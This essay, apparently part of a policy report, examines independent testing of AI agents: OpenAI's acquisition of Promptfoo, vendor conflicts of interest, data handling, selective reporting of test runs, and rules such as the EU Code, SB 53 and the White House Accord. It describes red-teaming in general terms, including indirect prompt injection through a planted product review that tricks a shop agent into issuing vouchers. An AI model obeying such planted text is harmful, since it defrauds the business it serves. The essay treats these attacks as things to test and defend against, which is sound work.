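Ian Webster led a team building AI products at the chat company Discord and found that existing security tools couldn't test them. He started Promptfoo in his spare time, and in 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* describes how the software works. The user connects Promptfoo to an AI application through its chat interface or an API, and AI models then simulate users and attackers. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and uses that analysis to refine the next attempt. It looks for prompt injection, leaks of private data and more ordinary failures, such as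 a customer-service agent that promises something the company can't deliver.

Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* says that by March 2026 more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, 130,000 were active each month, and its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. Some users were OpenAI's direct competitors. The Next Web mentions teams at Anthropic and Google, and Promptfoo's *Secure Your LLM Applications* lists Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies where it had run tests. The company had only 23 employees. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts its reported value at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025.

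OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, a platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. It did not disclose the price. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, and Webster and D'Angelo promised that it would continue to support many companies' models. According to the project's public page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, copy, change and redistribute the code.

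In June, OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its product for testing AI applications, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. Customers have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warns them to validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it.

OpenAI's *Red teaming* presents the free tool alongside a managed service that the company sells to large customers. The same company can therefore supply the shop's model, the platform its agent runs on, the software that tests the agent and a managed service. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for flaws in open-source or other third-party code. These rules help prevent misuse, but they also prevent outsiders from using the service to test a rival's product uninvited.

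### Which parts OpenAI controls

OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to test both its own models and its rivals'. It could make the tool worse at finding faults in its own models, or use it to learn about faults in other companies' models. There is no public evidence that it has done either. How easily it could do so unnoticed depends on which part of the software is involved.

Users can inspect the code that runs on their own computers. If OpenAI added a rule that favored its own models, anyone could find it. If OpenAI dropped support for Anthropic's models, the project's other contributors could copy the last good version and continue developing it. Such a copy, called a fork, protects users against an owner who neglects or distorts open-source software. Users can also choose another company's model, or one on their own computer, to grade the results.

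But a fork would not include Promptfoo's servers, which by default run the AI models that write the attacks and grade the replies, as Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* explains. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the tests that only work with those servers, including tests for harmful content and bias, several of the more advanced jailbreak methods, a set of tests for online shops, and indirect prompt injection, such as a planted boot review. The shoe shop would therefore lose two of the tests it needs most if it used the free version without the company's servers.

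The free version is also limited to 10,000 probes, or requests to the system under test, per month, even if the user supplies the models. A fork could remove the limit from the code, but its users would have to replace the tests that run on Promptfoo's servers.

OpenAI also decides what the team works on next. This may matter more than deliberate bias, because a tool can make a model look safer than it is by lacking the attacks that work on it. If the developers spent a year on attacks against agents built on Frontier and did little about a new weakness in rival systems, the rivals would look safer than they are. The same would happen for OpenAI's models if the developers put off work on a weakness in those. Nobody can find either problem by reading the code, since the missing attack isn't there.

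OpenAI also has good reasons to make sure Promptfoo reports faults accurately. It wants businesses to trust agents with real work, and a fault that Promptfoo finds before launch does less damage than one that customers find afterwards. The incentive is probably strongest for faults in a customer's instructions or data, which the customer can fix. A fault in the underlying model is less welcome, because OpenAI has to fix it and competitors can point to it. OpenAI also keeps its strongest known attacker, GPT-Red, for internal use, so Promptfoo's users can't test OpenAI's models as thoroughly as OpenAI can.

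Running a second tool from another owner is a sensible check, but established tools already disagree about which model is weakest, so a small bias could look like an ordinary difference between them. Running old and new versions of Promptfoo side by side also has limits, because saving the old local code doesn't save the attack model or grader on Promptfoo's servers.

Other model developers already own testing tools, as Microsoft does with PyRIT. The Promptfoo purchase is more worrying because an independent company built the tool and competitors adopted it for that reason, and because so much of it runs on the owner's servers.

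### Security companies buy testing firms

Security companies have bought several other testing firms. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI. Protect AI had already bought the automated red-teaming firm SydeLabs, according to KMWorld's *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs*. Zscaler (2025) announced in November 2025 that it had bought SPLX, another automated red-teaming firm. Red Hat, which sells open-source business software, has bought Chatterbox Labs for its safety tests and guardrails.

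Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler have less reason than OpenAI to favour a particular model, but they sell protection against the attacks their tests find. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* lists red teaming and runtime protection, which guards a live system, among the products the deal combines. A combined product can be convenient, because if a test gets a voucher through a planted review, the vendor can sell the shop a filter that stops it. But the vendor gains if its filter looks effective, so the shop should check the filter with attacks the vendor didn't write. Red Hat's position is closer to OpenAI's, because its parent company, IBM, trains AI models.

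The sale of a testing company can also change who holds its customers' old results. Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers consumers but not business customers, allows the company to pass personal information to a buyer as part of a merger. A business customer's protection depends on its own contract. The shop could ask for a contract that gives it notice before any change of ownership and time to delete its data, since a firm that was independent when it ran the tests may later belong to the shop's model supplier.

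### Where prompts and results go

In a Promptfoo test, software on the shop's computer sends each attack to the shop's agent and receives the reply. The shop can view the results on the same computer. If the shop keeps the default settings and has no suitable account of its own, Promptfoo receives the description of the agent that it uses to write the attacks. To grade a reply, it also receives the attack, the reply and the grading criteria, so it has the text of any attack that succeeds in getting a free voucher.

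If the shop adds a key for its OpenAI account, most of this material goes through that account instead. Before the purchase, the two routes led to different companies, but now both lead to OpenAI. The shop can avoid them by choosing other models for both jobs and turning off remote generation, but it then loses the tests that need Promptfoo's servers. It also has to avoid features such as cloud storage and sharing, and turn off the software's usage reports, which include the types of test but not the prompts or replies.

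Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* describes a paid version that runs on the customer's own equipment, for those who need all the tests and complete isolation. A rival developer that wants to hide its weaknesses from OpenAI would probably need this version or a different tool. A small shop may decide that protecting its voucher rules isn't worth the expense.

Other platforms hold the results themselves. Superagent (2026), a US vendor, sells an automated red-teaming service that attacks a customer's live agent and presents the findings on a dashboard. Under its published standard contract, the customer owns the reports and can delete them at any time. Superagent stores them with a database company and uses its own models and those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to run attacks and analyse replies. Those companies do not train on the material, but they process it,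 so using Superagent does not keep a customer's results away from model developers.

Superagent promises not to train its models on customer data, but its terms let it use anonymised and combined data from its tests to train internal models, improve its attacks, publish research and create benchmarks. The customer grants this right permanently and cannot withdraw it. Other customers benefit, because an attack that works on the shoe shop's agent may help to protect a bookshop's. But removing the shop's name may not hide much if the attack depends on an unusual returns policy.

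Promptfoo's consumer notice likewise allows the company to use de-identified information for any purpose. OpenAI's *Business terms* are stricter and bar OpenAI from using customers' content to develop or improve the services those terms cover. The shop should therefore ask the vendor to confirm in writing which terms apply to its test results.

| Set-up | Who writes and grades the attacks? | Where are the results? |
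|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, default settings | Promptfoo's hosted models | The user's computer, with material for grading sent to Promptfoo |
| Promptfoo, remote generation off | Models the user chooses, with fewer tests | The user's computer |
| Promptfoo, on-premise | Models on the customer's own equipment | The customer's own equipment |
| Superagent | Superagent, using its own and other companies' models | Superagent's hosted database |
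| Inspect | The user, with models the user chooses | The user's computer |

Suppose Superagent's tests show that the shop's agent gives out customers' addresses. Superagent must keep the report confidential, and the shop is responsible for what it tells its own users. Superagent may disclose the report when the law compels it, but has no general right to warn the people affected. The model's developer may not hear about the problem either, even if the same weakness affects thousands of other agents. A hired expert under an ordinary confidentiality clause would be in much the same position, but would at least know about the leak and could press the shop to act. With a platform, it's possible that nobody at the vendor ever reads the result.

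Superagent also warns in its contract that its service may miss weaknesses, is no substitute for manual testing by qualified professionals and does not certify compliance with any law or standard. In most cases it caps its liability at the greater of $500 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months. If the shop tells its customers that Superagent's tests prove the agent safe, it is promising more than Superagent does.

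### Rerunning a test until it passes

A customer can make its agent look safer by changing a platform's settings. If the results vary by chance, it can also do this by rerunning the same test until it gets a good result.

Suppose the shop's agent gives out a voucher in 2% of attempts, and each test consists of 100 independent attempts. The chance that a single test finds nothing is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the shop runs the test r times, the chance of at least one clean result is:

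1 − (1 − 0.98^100)^r

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one clean run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 94% |

Ten runs would produce about 20 vouchers in 1,000 attempts, but the shop would probably have at least one report showing 0 in 100. Promptfoo's free monthly allowance covers 100 such runs, enough to make a clean report almost certain. Every number in that report would be correct, and readers would be misled only because they didn't know about the other runs.

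Good testing requires repetition, so a high number of runs is not suspicious in itself, but the shop should report all of them together. If it has repaired the agent, it should give the results from before and after the repair.

A company can also report selectively without rerunning any tests. It might publish the results for prompt injection and leave out those for misleading answers, or report on the English version of its agent and not the Malay one. It is hard to tell how often companies do any of this, because the unpublished results normally stay on their own computers or in a private account.

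A log of every run would show investors and auditors the unfavourable results only if the customer couldn't delete them. Superagent's customers can remove any result from the dashboard. This protects customers who worry about a leak, but it also lets them remove every unfavourable run before an investor or auditor looks.

The vendor could keep a minimal record of each run after the customer deletes the details. The record could contain the date, the version of the agent, the number of attempts and a hash, which is a short code computed from the full results. If anyone changes the results, the code no longer matches. The hash doesn't reveal the attacks, so the record would be of little use to a thief. An outside reader who was shown one test could see that the shop had run ten and ask for the other nine. A determined cheat could still run the trial tests on another platform, but the record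 would make casual selection of results harder.

### Inspect and software from assessors

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, avoids some of these problems. It is open source, and the institute doesn't sell AI models or guardrails. Users choose their own graders, and by default Inspect saves its logs on the user's computer. No vendor has to see the results, although any outside company that supplies a model for the test will see the prompts sent to that model.

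The shop would have to supply its own tests, though, whereas Promptfoo can write them from a short description of the agent. Public ownership doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since the institute depends on developers for early access to their models and the government that funds it wants the AI industry to grow. Those pressures are easier to accept when users can read the framework's code and run it themselves. However, Inspect doesn't prevent selective reporting, because users can delete its log files.

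Some organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo Research and Transluce, also offer software. Transluce's Docent helps people search through long records of what AI agents did. Shared tools can make an assessor's work easier to check, since others can apply the same method to the same records. But if a developer became a large customer for an assessor's software, a harsh report could cost the assessor those sales, even if it charged nothing for the report. Transluce refused payment for its OpenAI assessment, which addresses only part of this problem. An assessor that sells software should also disclose what it earns from the companies it assesses.

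### A licence that forbade testing

Testing software is of no use to a customer whose licence forbids testing. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that was about to become one of the first academic customers for a startup's AI product. The school had AI governance experts and a standing committee on AI, but the licence would have barred it from carrying out any "test or review" of the system.

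Last-minute negotiations removed the restriction. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the clause may have been part of the vendor's standard form. Either explanation is a reason to ask for such a clause to be removed, because the vendor may agree quite easily. This one case doesn't show how common these clauses are. A less expert buyer could easily have missed the clause. For a US federal agency buying a system that affects people's rights, the same clause would have conflicted with government purchasing rules.

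The shoe shop needs similar permission from the developer of its model before it sends thousands of hostile prompts. Under Superagent's contract, the customer promises that testing won't break anyone else's terms and must cover Superagent's costs if a third party complains. The best time to settle this is before the shop signs with the developer, when it can still choose another model. The shop should ask for the right to test the agent with any software or assessor it likes, keep the results and show them to others.

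## What laws and standards ask of an independent assessor

Hardly any law gives the shoe shop the right to test its own agent, so it has to negotiate for that right. Most rules on outside testing concern the few companies that train the most capable models. Some carry fines, while others are only promises or proposals. A developer could meet some of them, but not others, by running a platform on its own model and publishing the report.

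### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, attack it to look for failures, and document the results. The Act lets the developer do this work itself. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, developers are expected to involve outsiders.

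The Code is not a law, and companies choose whether to sign it. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, have to show it some other way. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties with fines on 2 August 2026, so the Code matters more in late 2026 than it did in its first year.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or safer, which would cover many minor updates. It can also skip it if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when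 it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second exception is understandable because few people do this work, but the developer judges who is qualified, so a reluctant company could set very strict criteria.

Under the Code, evaluators are broadly independent if they don't depend on the developer for money or management and reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. The Code sets no threshold for how much income from one client makes an evaluator dependent.

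The Code also calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". In their interpretation, which is not the Commission's, these correspond to their own levels AL1 to AL3. "Best practice" is a weak guarantee if it simply means what most developers do, because a chat window might then count as appropriate access if all developers gave outsiders nothing more.

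A developer's own platform report could help it meet the Act's duty to test, but would not count as outside evaluation under the Code. An independent firm that ran the same software on the developer's model might qualify as an outside evaluator if it had enough access and time. These rules don't cover the shoe shop, which only rents its model.

### State laws that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

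SB 53 requires developers to disclose outside testing but not to arrange any. On its face, a developer that used no outsiders could comply by saying so. The law sets no test of independence and no minimum access, so a developer could rely entirely on its own platform if it described the results honestly. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030.

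Disclosure still has some value, because a company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a penalty. A lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack already draws on the act, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The law's details may also change. Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan advised California's technology department on implementing it in September 2026.

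New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows much the same approach, requiring large developers to explain their use of outside assessors but not to hire any.

There is no federal equivalent. The Next Web reported in mid-2026 that no US statute required anyone to evaluate a model before release, and that companies could leave their testing agreements with the government's centre, CAISI, at any time. CAISI has nevertheless carried out more than 40 evaluations under those agreements, some of them of unreleased models, according to NIST. In August, the White House said it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

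A government assessor doesn't need a developer's fees, but it can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the centre, now named CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. An assessor that answers to the White House may find it harder to publish a harsh report on a company the White House wants to do well.

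### A voluntary accord with deadlines

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

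The Accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". According to the Accord's text, legislators may eventually turn the measures into law.

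In December the companies added dates. Each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by that same January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House published the dates on 3 December, so a company that had not yet started looking had four weeks to find an auditor, about the length of the public call that the EU Code gives as an example. Companies will probably name assessors they already work with.

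The Accord doesn't define independence either. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them. It might also agree to a narrow scope, and customers might take its clean report as approval of the whole system. The Accord's wording allows both, so Desai's commercial interest doesn't invalidate the criticism.

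The wording also helps in judging OpenAI's embedded assessments, which Mowshowitz says the company presents as meeting the Accord. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the outside assessor should assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring fits that description closely, while Goodfire's help with debugging training runs fits it less well. No one has the authority to rule on whether the four agreements together are enough to meet the Accord.

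Developers could use a testing platform for the Accord's internal controls, and their internal teams could cite the results. But a report that a company produces about itself can't reasonably count as the outside assessment.

### Conditions that assessors have proposed

Assessors have tried to fill some of these gaps themselves. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions on access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. It has no legal force unless a law or contract adopts it. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists AEF-1's lead author, Conrad Stosz, as a contributor from Transluce, so at least one organisation that has since negotiated with OpenAI was involved in the standard.

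AEF-1 calls for enough access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as Charnock and colleagues quote it, so the amount depends on the question. Testing whether the shop's agent gives vouchers to strangers may require only the chat window, a way to plant reviews and the voucher records. Testing whether a model has learned to hide a bad tendency may require its earlier versions and its internals. An assessor can use this wording to refuse a job when the access is too limited for the claim the client wants to make. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't say when each kind of access becomes necessary, so the assessor and client still have to argue about it.

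Brundage and colleagues go much further, proposing that an auditor check a frontier developer's safety and security claims against private evidence and judge its practices against the relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. It would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

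Since audits will differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level, or AAL:

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of practice in January 2026 and want it as a minimum for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
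- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. Brundage and colleagues don't think this is feasible yet.
- At AAL-4, which is also out of reach for now, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the result.

These levels differ from AL1 to AL3, which describe what an assessor can see and do. An assessor could have full white-box access to a model and still deliver an AAL-1 audit if it took the company's word about who uses and monitors the model. METR's autumn work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, though Brundage and colleagues wrote too early to grade it.

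To protect the auditor's judgement, they propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, a report on the shop's agent would expire when the developer replaced the underlying model.

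Their plan does include automated testing. Experts would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, while software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as the model's behaviour. But the auditor has to vouch for the results, so a company couldn't use its own dashboard instead.

| Rule | Binding? | Who it covers | Independence | Access | Would a self-run platform report be enough? |
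|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Signatories with the most capable models | No dependence on the developer or control by it | "Appropriate" | No, unless an exception applies |
| SB 53 | Yes | Large frontier developers | No test | No minimum | Yes, if honestly described |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No test | No minimum | Yes, if honestly described |
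| White House Accord | No | Six signatories | Required but undefined | Undefined | Only for the internal layers |
| AEF-1 | Only if a law or contract adopts it | Outside evaluations | Minimum conditions | Enough for the property under test | No |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | No | Frontier developers | Disclosure, standard terms, cooling-off | Deeper at each level | No, though software can support the audit |

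### Certifying people, processes or firms

The shop can't hire METR, and none of these rules tells it which ordinary testing firm to trust. The UK government considered that problem in its 2025 roadmap, where DSIT compared three routes to quality:

- Certify professionals. An individual earns a certificate or, more demandingly, joins a register after an authority assesses their skills, as dentists do.
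- Certify processes. A testing firm gets a quality mark for a particular procedure, such as a bias audit.
- Accredit firms. The national accreditation body, UKAS, checks that a firm works competently, impartially and consistently.

DSIT put professionals first, mainly because the market wasn't ready to certify processes or accredit firms. Certifying a process requires agreement on what a good process looks like, and DSIT thought a certificate might suggest agreement that didn't exist. Assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client, so certifying one procedure may not show much about the quality of a whole job. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for computer security, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the expense. Accrediting firms is difficult because UKAS needs standards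 to assess them against, and few exist. UKAS has begun a pilot for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, but a well-managed company can still have an agent that makes mistakes, such as handing out vouchers it shouldn't.

DSIT judged that a regulated body would be premature, even for professionals. It asked a consortium to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an assessor needs, and suggested that auditors could be certified first. Until then, buyers have few ways to judge an assessor. Some certificates in AI assurance already exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

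Certifying people before processes suits managed services better than platforms. A buyer can ask whether the experts on a job hold a certificate, but a platform's tests may run without any expert involved. DSIT has left process certification for later, though it would suit platforms well because software can follow the same procedure every time. Gujarat's certified auditors also showed that a certificate of skill doesn't make an assessor independent.

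### Researchers whom nobody invited

All these schemes assume that a company has given the assessor access. Some researchers test AI systems without asking the company's permission, so it can't narrow their scope, choose their methods or edit their report. They also have no fee or future contract to lose. But the company can close their accounts or sue them, so they still take a risk by reporting honestly.

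Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading AI developers' policies, which found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The developers' terms of service often prohibited the researchers' tests, and companies sometimes suspended people who reported flaws. Many leading companies had promised at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have more protection, through company policies, established practices for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

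The best argument for a safe harbour is that it widens the range of people who look for flaws. Thousands of specialists know subjects that no assessor's staff could cover, and some will try things that neither a contract nor a vendor's attack library includes, so they raise coverage in the detection model. They are also the only assessors in this section whom the tested company hasn't chosen or approved.

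Companies fairly object that a researcher's attack looks the same in the logs as a criminal's, and that a careless test can hurt real customers. The usual answer is to protect testers only under certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice, and want someone to remain liable for any harm a test causes. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against certain outside evaluators who avoid disrupting the service, misusing people's data or using their findings to make threats. The company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. However, this promise covers evaluators whom the developer has accepted for access after release, so it doesn't fully protect someone who never applied.

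A safe harbour also can't give researchers access to a model's internals. A developer's promise would not bind its customers, so someone who planted a review to get a voucher from the shop's agent would also need the shop's permission. The shop could publish a short policy that allows such tests, as long as people stop at one voucher, stay out of other customers' orders and report what they find. Even Pen Test Partners, an established security firm, was accused of blackmail after it reported flaws to Eurostar.

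### Whether standards come too early

DSIT's worry about certifying processes applies to standards in general. If a standard requires today's methods, assessors may keep using them after better ones appear, because clients need the old ones to get certified. Developers may also train their models to pass the required tests.

If a regulator had written AgentDojo's fixed attack into a standard, an undefended agent built on GPT-5 Mini would have passed with a perfect score, though an adaptive attacker could still have broken it. The shop might then have paid for a certificate that left it worse off than having none, because it would have had less reason to keep looking for weaknesses.

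But buyers without a standard can't tell a deep test from a shallow one. Suppose two firms each tell the shop that they found no serious faults. One spent an afternoon sending stock prompts, and the other spent three weeks with the agent's logs and a practice copy. If the reports look alike, the shop will probably choose the cheaper firm next time, and the more thorough one will struggle to charge for its extra work. Desai's complaint about the Accord describes the same problem among developers, who can meet the commitment while spending very different amounts.

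The objection is strongest against standards that prescribe particular tests, and much weaker against those that govern how assessors work and what they report. A standard could require every report to state who paid, how long the test took, what access the assessor had, how many attempts it made, whether the attacks adapted to the target and what the client removed. These requirements would not go out of date when somebody invented a better attack, and the disclosures would have shown a careful reader how little that perfect score meant. Brundage and colleagues take roughly this approach, standardizing the process and report structure but letting the auditor choose the methods. A standard that does prescribe tests can at least require new ones regularly. Desai points to a scheme from a US accountants' body and a certification company that retests AI agents every quarter.

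Disclosure has limits, because the shop's managers may not know whether grey-box access or 300 attempts is a lot. A grade such as AAL-1 would be easier for them to use, but someone has to stop assessors from awarding themselves a higher one. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. No such body exists for AI, so developers and the assessors they admit still largely decide between themselves what "appropriate", "sufficient" and "independent" mean.
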